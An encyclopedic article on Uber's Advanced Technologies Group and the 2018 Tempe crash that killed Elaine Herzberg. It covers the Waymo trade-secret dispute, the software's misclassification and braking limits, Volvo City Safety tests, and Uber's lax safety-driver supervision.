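# Uber Advanced Technologies Group and the 2018 Tempe self-driving fatality

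## Uber's self-driving unit, from its founding in 2015 to its sale in 2020

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Uber ATG developed and tested the ride-hailing company's self-driving vehicles. Uber founded the unit in Pittsburgh in 2015 and sold it to Aurora, another self-driving car developer, in December 2020.

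### How the test car worked

Uber ATG had fitted the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV, with its own automated driving system, meaning the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving on the routes they are designed for. The fullest public account of it is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. The NTSB cannot regulate or assign legal blame.

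A single lidar unit on the roof measured distance by sending out laser light and timing its reflection. It scanned the full circle around the car to a range of more than 100 metres. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves, reaching 180 metres in their narrow long-range mode. Eleven cameras covered the surroundings, and the forward-facing ones also read traffic signs and lights. The computers took up so much room that Uber ATG removed the third row of seats.

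The software combined all these readings into a constantly updated picture of the street. It tracked each object it detected, classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", predicted where it would go, and adjusted the car's path to avoid it.

The self-driving system would switch on only on routes that Uber ATG had mapped. Staff first drove each route by hand while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs, slopes and nearby buildings, and the company turned the recordings into a detailed map. On later trips, the system compared its sensor readings with the map to work out where the car was. It used GPS for this only when someone switched it on. The route in Tempe on the night of the crash was an 11.2-mile loop that included the city's downtown. Uber ATG limited its cars there to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but it did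 not restrict driving after dark.

Uber ATG knew that its unfinished software would make mistakes, and it relied on a safety driver, called a "vehicle operator" in official reports, to catch them. By March 2018 each car had one safety driver. The company's procedures required the driver to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over when a collision threatened. The driver also had to report anything unusual through a tablet in the cabin. Steering, braking or accelerating manually switched the automated driving system off immediately.

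### Why Uber wanted its own cars

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until June 2017, told a court in 2018 that after Google invested in Uber, the plan was to use Google's self-driving cars in Uber's service. According to AP's *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, he said he heard rumours in 2014 that Google was planning its own ride-hailing service, and was rebuffed when he tried to reach Larry Page, who then ran Google. In 2015 he hired robotics engineers from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, many of them from its National Robotics Engineering Center, and started a self-driving division around them. He testified that Page "was very upset that we were doing his thing".

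Kalanick told this story in his own defense, but internal Google documents shown at the same trial support part of it. They included plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025.

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars existential to the company, according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. In a 2016 interview, he said that if a rival developed them first, it could run a cheaper or better service and Uber would be finished. A self-driving service could be cheaper because most of what a passenger pays for an Uber ride goes to the driver. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) described a company with nearly unprecedented quarterly losses, and self-driving cars as its way of eliminating driver pay.

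In August 2016, Uber and Volvo announced a $300 million joint project in which Volvo would supply cars ready for a self-driving system and Uber would add its own. A month later, Uber began offering some Pittsburgh customers rides in self-driving cars, at first Ford Fusions, with Uber employees in the front seats to take over when necessary.

### The dispute with Waymo

Kalanick was already unhappy with the pace of the Carnegie Mellon group. Late in 2015 he began talking to Anthony Levandowski, a star engineer on Google's self-driving project, which became a separate company called Waymo a year later. The record of what Levandowski did next comes largely from *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), in which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts he thought Waymo would likely prove at trial.

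On 11 December 2015 Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files (9.7 gigabytes) from a password-protected store of designs. Three days later he attached a portable storage device to the laptop holding the files for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop. In January he told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" the project's lidar at a new company, then resigned without notice. The new company, Otto, worked on self-driving trucks. Uber bought it in August 2016 for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work.

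Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. It had grown suspicious as more engineers left for Otto, and then a supplier mistakenly sent a Waymo employee an email about Otto and Uber. The email included drawings of a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own.

Alsup concluded that Uber likely knew, or at least should have known, that Levandowski had kept Waymo's files. In the *Omnibus Order* (2018) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also found that Uber had foreseen the lawsuit in January 2016, when it began the process of buying Otto. The preliminary terms signed that February included indemnity if Waymo sued over certain "Bad Acts", including trade secret theft. In March Uber hired a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, to check what Otto's people had taken from former employers. Its investigators found Google files on Levandowski's phone, laptop and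 storage drives, including 50,000 emails, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber*.

Levandowski also told the investigators that he had destroyed several disks of Google data after discussing them with Uber's executives. According to the forensic report, as described in Transport Topics' *Waymo Engineer Left Trail of Deleted Files En Route to Uber*, Kalanick responded that he should "do what he needed to do". Uber said in a court filing quoted by Fortune (2017) that Kalanick "emphatically" refused the information. Both accounts may be true. Alsup noted that a jury could read the destruction as an effort either to keep Waymo's secrets out of Uber or to hide them.

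Uber's main defence was that searches of its servers had found none of the 14,000 files and that its engineers had developed their lidar independently. It suggested that Levandowski had taken the files to secure a $120 million bonus from Google, but did not explain how they would have helped. Alsup saw an obvious omission in Uber's account of independent development, which left out Levandowski's own work. Waymo's case was also incomplete, since not all of the 121 trade secrets it listed qualified as secrets and it had traced few of them into Uber's technology. By the eve of trial the list was down to eight. Levandowski could perhaps have resolved these questions, but he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him in May 2017 when he refused to waive it.

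In November 2017, with the trial less than two weeks away, federal prosecutors told Alsup about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber intelligence manager whose lawyer had sent the company a 37-page letter of accusations that May. Alsup published it, with parts blacked out, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order and Public Refiling of Dkt. No. 2307-2* (2017). Jacobs alleged that Uber's security staff used self-deleting messages to keep evidence out of lawsuits, and that three of his colleagues had gone to Pittsburgh to teach the self-driving group the same methods. Somerville (2017) reported in *Uber should have given court an ex-employee's letter about 'fraud and theft'* that a court-appointed official found Uber should have handed over the letter but had not.

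The letter is weak evidence of theft from Waymo. It came from Jacobs, an employee pressing his own claim against Uber, which then paid him a settlement. On the witness stand, he backed away from the claim that he knew of Uber using covert tactics to steal Waymo's secrets, according to Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017). Alsup postponed the trial to February 2018. He barred the letter as hearsay, except to challenge Jacobs if he testified, and let Waymo present other evidence about the disappearing messages.

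At the trial, Waymo's lawyers confronted Kalanick with his old texts with Levandowski. Levandowski had written, "I just see this as a race and we need to win," adding that second place is first loser, and Kalanick agreed. In a later text, which AP also reported, Levandowski wanted a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can find". Kalanick denied none of it and said he had first heard the line about second place from his high school football coach. The texts are good evidence of how badly both men wanted to beat Google, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Uber used a stolen file.

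Waymo and Uber settled on 9 February 2018, in the first week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Waymo received 0.34% of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation cited by Fortune (2018), and Uber agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Waymo had earlier asked for at least $1 billion, an independent monitor and an apology, according to Carrier Management (2018). In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018), Dara Khosrowshahi, who had succeeded Kalanick as Uber's chief executive, expressed "regret" but did not apologize. He also wrote that he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber, a question on which no court has ruled.

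The dispute between Waymo and Uber has limited bearing on Herzberg's death. It concerned lidar that Uber was designing for itself. According to the NTSB, the car that hit her five weeks after the settlement used a lidar from Velodyne, an outside supplier.

### What Levandowski admitted, and who paid

The criminal case continued for three more years. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of trade secret theft, one for each of 33 documents, and in March 2020 he pleaded guilty to a single count, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020). That count concerned a set of weekly progress updates on Google's project. According to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he admitted downloading thousands of project files and taking this one with the intent to benefit himself and Uber. His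 admission of intent does not establish that anyone at Uber saw the document. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts in return for the plea.

Alsup, who also presided over the criminal case, called Levandowski's offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". In August 2020 he sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499 in restitution. Levandowski served none of the prison term because the court had let him remain free until the pandemic eased, and he was pardoned first. Donald Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2021, in his last hours as president, with support from the investor Peter Thiel and others, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*.

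The pardon did not affect the much larger sum Levandowski owed Google. Google had begun a private arbitration against him in October 2016, and in December 2019 the panel found that he and Otto's co-founder, Lior Ron, had competed unfairly and broken their duty of loyalty by starting a rival with Google's technology and employees, as Paresh Dave reported for Reuters. Ron settled for $9.7 million, which Uber paid in full, according to Business Insider. Levandowski kept contesting the case, but on 4 March 2020 a San Francisco court confirmed an award of $179 million against him, made up of his $120 million bonus, interest and legal fees. He filed for bankruptcy the same day.

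He argued that Uber owed the money because it had signed an indemnification agreement with him in April 2016 as part of the Otto deal. Uber disputed this and brought counterclaims, including fraud. The three parties settled in Levandowski, Uber and Google's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Uber agreed to pay Google an undisclosed sum and to give Levandowski $2 million, which he could use only to pay claims in his bankruptcy. Bloomberg News (2022) reported that Levandowski had to pay Google $25 million. Neither he nor Uber conceded the other's position, and no judge or jury has decided how far the 2016 indemnity reached or whether Waymo's secrets were used.

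### The sale to Aurora, and Uber since

Khosrowshahi had inherited both the lawsuit and the unit. In his settlement statement, he still called self-driving technology crucial to the future of transportation. Morris noted that in early 2018 Uber planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December, but Herzberg's death ended that timetable.

Uber reported spending $457 million on research and development for Uber ATG and related programmes in 2018, when it had no commercial self-driving service. In April 2019, just before Uber listed on the stock market, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

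A year later the pandemic cut deeply into Uber's ride business. Khosrowshahi, under pressure to show a profit, began shedding ventures that would not earn money soon. In December 2020 Uber sold ATG to Aurora, a self-driving specialist. Uber took its payment in Aurora shares and also invested $400 million in cash in the company. The deal left Uber with roughly a quarter of Aurora, and Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board.

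Kalanick had thought Uber needed to own the technology. His successor has bet that Uber can rely on its customer base instead, because developers of self-driving cars will want access to it. Waymo was among the first developers to test this strategy. Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in 2023 in Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg died.

Uber is also spending heavily on other companies' self-driving taxis. By June 2026 it had reportedly invested $500 million in Nuro, a developer of automated driving systems, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*. Part of the money depends on Nuro testing its cars without safety drivers and beginning to carry passengers. Uber has committed another $500 million to Lucid, which builds the vehicles for that service, and up to $1.25 billion through 2031 to the carmaker Rivian for a separate fleet. That fleet could grow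 to 50,000 vehicles, with the first 10,000 due from 2028. If fully paid, the three investments will total $2.25 billion, close to five times what Uber reported spending on its own programme in 2018.

Aurora turned to freight and began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Raquel Urtasun, formerly Uber ATG's chief scientist, founded Waabi in Toronto in 2021 to develop self-driving trucks. Levandowski was running Pronto.ai, a maker of driver-assistance technology, when the grand jury indicted him, according to FleetOwner's *Levandowski among dozens of last-day Trump pardon recipients* (2021). The company replaced him, but he later returned and worked on automating dump trucks in quarries.

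## How the car failed to stop: the vehicle's data and later tests

The car's sensors picked up Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, walking her bicycle from left to right across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, and had walked about 10 feet out from the kerb of the central median. The car was doing 44 mph in the right-hand through lane, where the limit was 45 mph. It had room to stop gently, but the automated driving system did not start slowing down for her until the last fifth of a second, if at all.

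### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber gave the NTSB the system's recorded data and a playback of its sensor readings, which investigators used to build a timeline. The table shows the car's speed, how the software classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
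| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates: vehicle, other | Alternates: stationary, along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
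| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected Herzberg first, and all later classifications of her came from the lidar. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel up the road in the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It then planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer steer around her, and the system registered an emergency.

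The safety driver turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated driving system. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. Before the impact, the car had slowed by almost 6 mph for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Uber supplied the evidence on its own system. The chief of staff of its self-driving unit also belonged to the three-person group named in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, with an NTSB investigator and a Volvo adviser. Volvo's factory-fitted modules independently recorded the car's movements, and the NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. No second recording exists for the system's labels and predicted paths, but these records are so damaging to Uber that it is hard to see what the company would have gained by altering them.

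The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Velodyne, which made the lidar, said the sensor could detect a pedestrian with a bicycle and that Uber's software decided whether to brake, according to *Reality check* (2018), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Velodyne had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timeline supports its account, since the lidar was returning readings of the pedestrian for more than five seconds.

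### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Once the software had labelled an object, it predicted the object's path using a goal it assumed for objects of that type, such as following the lane for a vehicle in traffic. It also used the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already found it.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Without earlier positions, it could not work out the object's direction or speed. The software changed Herzberg's label repeatedly, including several times in little over a second.

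The software assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as standing still at their latest position and ignored them unless that position was directly in the car's path. So while Herzberg had this label, the software did not treat her steady walk towards the car's lane as a hazard until she reached the lane.

The software also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian. Herzberg was 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

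Even if the software had kept her tracking history, it might have mispredicted her path. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her label had stayed the same long enough for the software to have a short history. Both times it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

The NTSB is less clear about why the software never recognised a pedestrian. One passage of its final report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalking. Elsewhere the report says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. That would explain why the software mispredicted the pedestrian's path, but not why it failed to classify her as a pedestrian.

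*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), a study of how to debug self-driving software, uses the crash to illustrate the difficulty of identifying which component caused an error. The wrong predicted path could have come from a fault in the prediction software or from a bad label it received. The study proposes asking what would have happened if one component had worked correctly while the other stayed the same.

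### How the system handled an emergency

Uber had set two limits on automated braking. The first capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which takes about 16 mph off the car's speed every second. Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road. The second limit capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum.

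If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than this, the software treated the situation as an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver that the delay had begun.

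If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake at the maximum just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

These rules made hard braking unlikely for a hazard that stayed in place. By definition, an emergency was a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and driving towards the hazard for another second made the collision even harder to prevent. The car would brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for example because the person had moved almost out of the way.

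In Herzberg's case, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication lag, it is unclear whether the slowdown began before the driver took the wheel.

Uber said it had added the delay because the unfinished software might make an extreme manoeuvre in response to a danger that did not exist. This was a reasonable worry. When IIHS staff drove a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles on its driver-assistance system, it slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them where trees cast shadows on the road. The slowdowns were mild, but IIHS warned that more forceful ones could cause crashes in heavy traffic.

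The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could make technical sense in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which left the safety driver as the only protection.

### Volvo's own braking system

The phrase "disabled emergency braking" often conflates the limits in Uber's software with a separate decision to switch off equipment that Volvo had built into the car. The XC90 came with City Safety, which warned the driver of a collision ahead and, if the driver did not react, applied the brakes itself, a function known as automatic emergency braking. City Safety responded to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 43 mph. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control.

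Some of the confusion comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. It quoted Uber as saying that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". It listed the Volvo functions separately, among other equipment that was also off. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) combined the two points and reported that Uber had switched off Volvo's braking function to reduce erratic behaviour.

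Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB different reasons for that decision. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make the switch-off automatic.

Both were real engineering problems, but Uber solved them with Volvo's help before it returned to public roads nine months after the crash. Until then, Uber's own software only partly replaced Volvo's functions. It braked less hard than the car could and, unlike City Safety, would not brake hard just to soften an impact. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and made testing on public roads riskier.

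### What immediate braking could have done

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of what would have happened if Uber's system had braked as soon as it registered the emergency. The recorded speeds allow an idealised calculation that ignores brake lag and assumes Herzberg was still in the car's path.

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) 1.2 seconds before impact. It averaged about 18.7 metres per second over the next second and 17.8 over the final 0.2 seconds, so it covered about 18.7 + 3.6 = 22.3 metres in those 1.2 seconds.

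Suppose first that the brakes had reached the full 7 m/s² instantly. The square of the speed at impact equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the braking multiplied by the distance:

19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60

The square root is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. The car would still have hit her, but at less than half the actual speed.

Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ ruled out such a sudden stop. If braking builds up from zero at that rate, the car loses 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds and travels 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds, slows by only 3.8 metres per second, and hits at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. The car was already slowing gently for its turn, and if the braking had built up from that level instead, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph.

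To cut the impact speed to between 31 and 35 mph, Uber would have had to remove the one-second delay and also let the car brake hard for a crash it could not prevent. Removing the delay alone would only have started the alert and gradual slowdown one second earlier, because the system would still have classified the crash as unavoidable. For a much lower speed, Uber would also have had to relax the jerk limit. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted and the same 7 m/s² maximum deceleration, the calculated impact speed is about 23 mph.

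Slowing down might have mattered a great deal. IIHS estimated what an alert driver could have done, and thought that slowing to 30 mph may have raised Herzberg's chances of survival. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car's arrival at her path by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for a walking person to cover about half a metre.

Recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped far more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from her and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both of Uber's limits. If the software had predicted then that she would keep walking, the situation would not have counted as an emergency under its own rules, and the car could have stopped about six metres short of her. The braking rules made the crash worse, but by the time they came into play, it was too late for the car to stop before reaching her.

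### Tests of Volvo's system

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded if it had been on. The company created 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, with walking speeds and crossing angles based on video from the car's forward-facing cameras, and combined them with the car's known position and speed. In the simulation, City Safety identified her as on a collision course at 50 metres. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

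With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possible movements, and nothing suggests they were equally likely, so 17 out of 20 does not amount to an 85% chance that Herzberg would have lived. In each variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the model could not test whether they would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

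The three low-speed impacts were also slower than Volvo's stated limits would suggest. According to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A car that started at about 43 mph would therefore still hit at 13 to 15 mph. The NTSB did not explain the difference. Volvo was also testing its own product, so physical tests by others are stronger evidence.

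Of these tests, those by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom most closely matched the crash. On a closed track, Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, though the NTSB did not report how often each happened. IIHS cited a Thatcham test in the dark as evidence that the system could brake for a pedestrian walking a bicycle at night. These results resolve much of the doubt about the sensors, but a dummy on a track cannot reproduce exactly how Herzberg moved or appeared to the sensors, and a standard XC90 did not have Uber's radars competing with Volvo's.

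Other tests support Thatcham's result only at lower speeds. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing the road. IIHS's track tests of the XC90, at 35 mph, also went well. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB wrote that it might have. That more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the Tempe car was travelling at roughly the top speed at which City Safety worked for pedestrians. It seems likely that the system would have made the impact much slower, and quite possible that it would have avoided the collision entirely.

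### Uber's changes and its own simulation

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed each of the design choices that had contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross. Uber had shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and Uber had raised the jerk limit fourfold, to 20 m/s³.

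Volvo's warning and braking functions also stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority when both sent a braking command. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

At the NTSB's request, Uber estimated what difference the changes would have made by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her. The result is plausible because, from 80 metres away, the car needed to brake at only about 2.5 m/s² to stop, well within even the old limits.

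Uber ran this test itself, on software it had revised with knowledge of the crash. Success in that one case does not show how the software would have handled a different person crossing a different road. The September version also contained changes beyond those Uber described, and the company tested them all together, so the simulation cannot show whether better labels or better predictions would have been enough on their own.

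It also doesn't show how many more false alarms the changes might have caused, and false alarms were Uber's original reason for the delay. The company told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased after it removed the delay. But by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is little evidence of how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph in Tempe.

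## How Uber ran its road tests: internal documents, interviews and the rules in force

Uber had to meet almost no special safety conditions to run its cars through Tempe at 45 mph. In December 2016 it had begun testing in San Francisco without the permit that California had required since 2014, arguing that it did not need one because a person in each car monitored the system. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber then moved them to Arizona.

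That week, people saw Uber's cars run red lights. According to Morris, Uber blamed a safety driver, but it emerged two months later that the automated driving system had been at fault.

### The rules in Arizona

An August 2015 executive order allowed companies to test self-driving cars in Arizona, with or without a person inside, and did not require them to apply. Its only condition for using the automated system was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the car if necessary.

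Governor Doug Ducey issued another order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. Companies testing empty cars now had to send the state's transportation department a written statement that, among other things, the cars could reach a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop, if the system failed. The department had no process for checking these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car only had to obey the laws for ordinary vehicles. The NTSB found that Uber never filed a statement or an application because it always had someone in the car.

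Federal rules added little oversight, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had no standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit reports on their own safety practices but did not require or evaluate these reports. Uber submitted one in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking did not break any federal rule, because NHTSA did not require cars to have it.

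Uber therefore decided for itself how many people to put in each car, how closely to supervise them and when its software was ready for a particular road.

### Warning signs before the crash

In March 2017, one of Uber's self-driving cars rolled onto its side in Tempe. Police found that the car was not at fault, so the rollover is poor evidence of a software problem.

Reports of how often safety drivers had to take over are more informative. The news site Recode obtained internal documents that month showing that Uber's drivers took over much more often than drivers in other companies' cars, according to Morris. A year later, The New York Times reported from other internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, wrote in March 2018 that drivers were taking over every one to three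 miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Intervention rates are a weak measure of safety, however. They depend on how difficult the roads are and what each company counts, and a cautious safety driver will push them up. California requires developers to report how often their systems disengage, but the NTSB noted the criticism that a developer could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations.

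An intervention rate also counts only the hazards to which someone responded. On the night of the crash, the automated driving system disengaged 19 minutes before the impact, and the driver switched it back on within seconds. The car then drove without another intervention until the driver grabbed the wheel just before the impact. By that measure, the drive would have looked successful until then. Still, if drivers were taking over every few miles, Uber had good reason to know how much its tests depended on their attention.

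### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg's death, Miller sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information made the email public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver's behaviour or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as saying that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". He added that cars were hitting something about every 15,000 miles. He thought that several drivers lacked proper vetting or training, and that Uber rarely dismissed those who repeatedly broke its rules. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns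 about self-driving vehicle programme* reports that in one incident a car drove along a pavement until its driver belatedly intervened, and that senior staff ignored the matter for several days.

He proposed better training and two people in every car. He also thought Uber could cut its test fleet by up to 85% and still collect the data it needed. According to Packt Hub, he wanted everyone on the project, from developers to safety drivers, to have the authority to ground the fleet over a safety problem.

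Miller left Uber three days after sending the email. Computing reported that a colleague said none of the recipients had replied. Uber later said it had considered Miller's concerns in its safety review after the crash.

Miller could not have been influenced by hindsight, and The Information checked his claims with current and former employees. But he may not have seen all of the car tests firsthand, since he was the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations, according to Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*.

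Uber's records suggest far fewer accidents. They list 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding Herzberg's death. That is about two a month, whereas damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 in February alone. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind. Uber's cars hit something only twice. One hit a bent bollard sticking into its lane, and the other hit a parked car after the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two incidents, passers-by vandalized the cars.

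Miller and Uber were probably counting different things. Uber's figure covers only autonomous mode. Miller was complaining about damaged cars in general and partly blamed the drivers, so his figure may include scrapes from when people were driving manually. He also described a single month, which could have been unusually bad.

The pavement incident fits none of the categories in Uber's records, perhaps because the car hit nothing. A count of collisions misses such events, even though they can reveal as much about the software as a crash can. The records also don't show how well Uber's cars were driving before other vehicles hit them. The NTSB did not report whether any of the 25 rear-end crashes happened because Uber's car braked unexpectedly.

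### From two people in the car to one

Miller asked for two people in each car only about five months after Uber had abandoned that arrangement. Until autumn 2017, one person sat behind the wheel and watched the road. A second, called an "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting anything unusual.

Uber gave both jobs to the driver during September and October. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the decision, according to Morris.

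While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only notes that took one or two touches, but even those required drivers to look away from the road. When drivers took over from the system, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and Uber told them to press one, if possible, to record whether the situation had been hazardous. The tablet was therefore a distraction just after something had gone wrong.

The NTSB concluded that the change had given the driver more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence could have reminded the driver to pay attention. An event tagger might not have seen Herzberg in time, since much of the job involved looking at a laptop. But a colleague in the next seat would have had most of the trip to notice that the driver kept looking down at a phone.

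### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Each car had a camera facing the driver. Uber said that managers checked the videos at random, but it could not show how often, because it kept records only when they found a violation. It also acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken Uber's ban on phone use, so Uber knew about the problem before the crash. Nobody knows how many videos the managers watched, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common phone use was. Uber's disciplinary policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. This gives some support to Miller's complaint about leniency.

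The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the driver before the Tempe crash. No colleague had reported her, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged employees to report each other's violations, but once drivers began working alone, there was no colleague in the car to see them.

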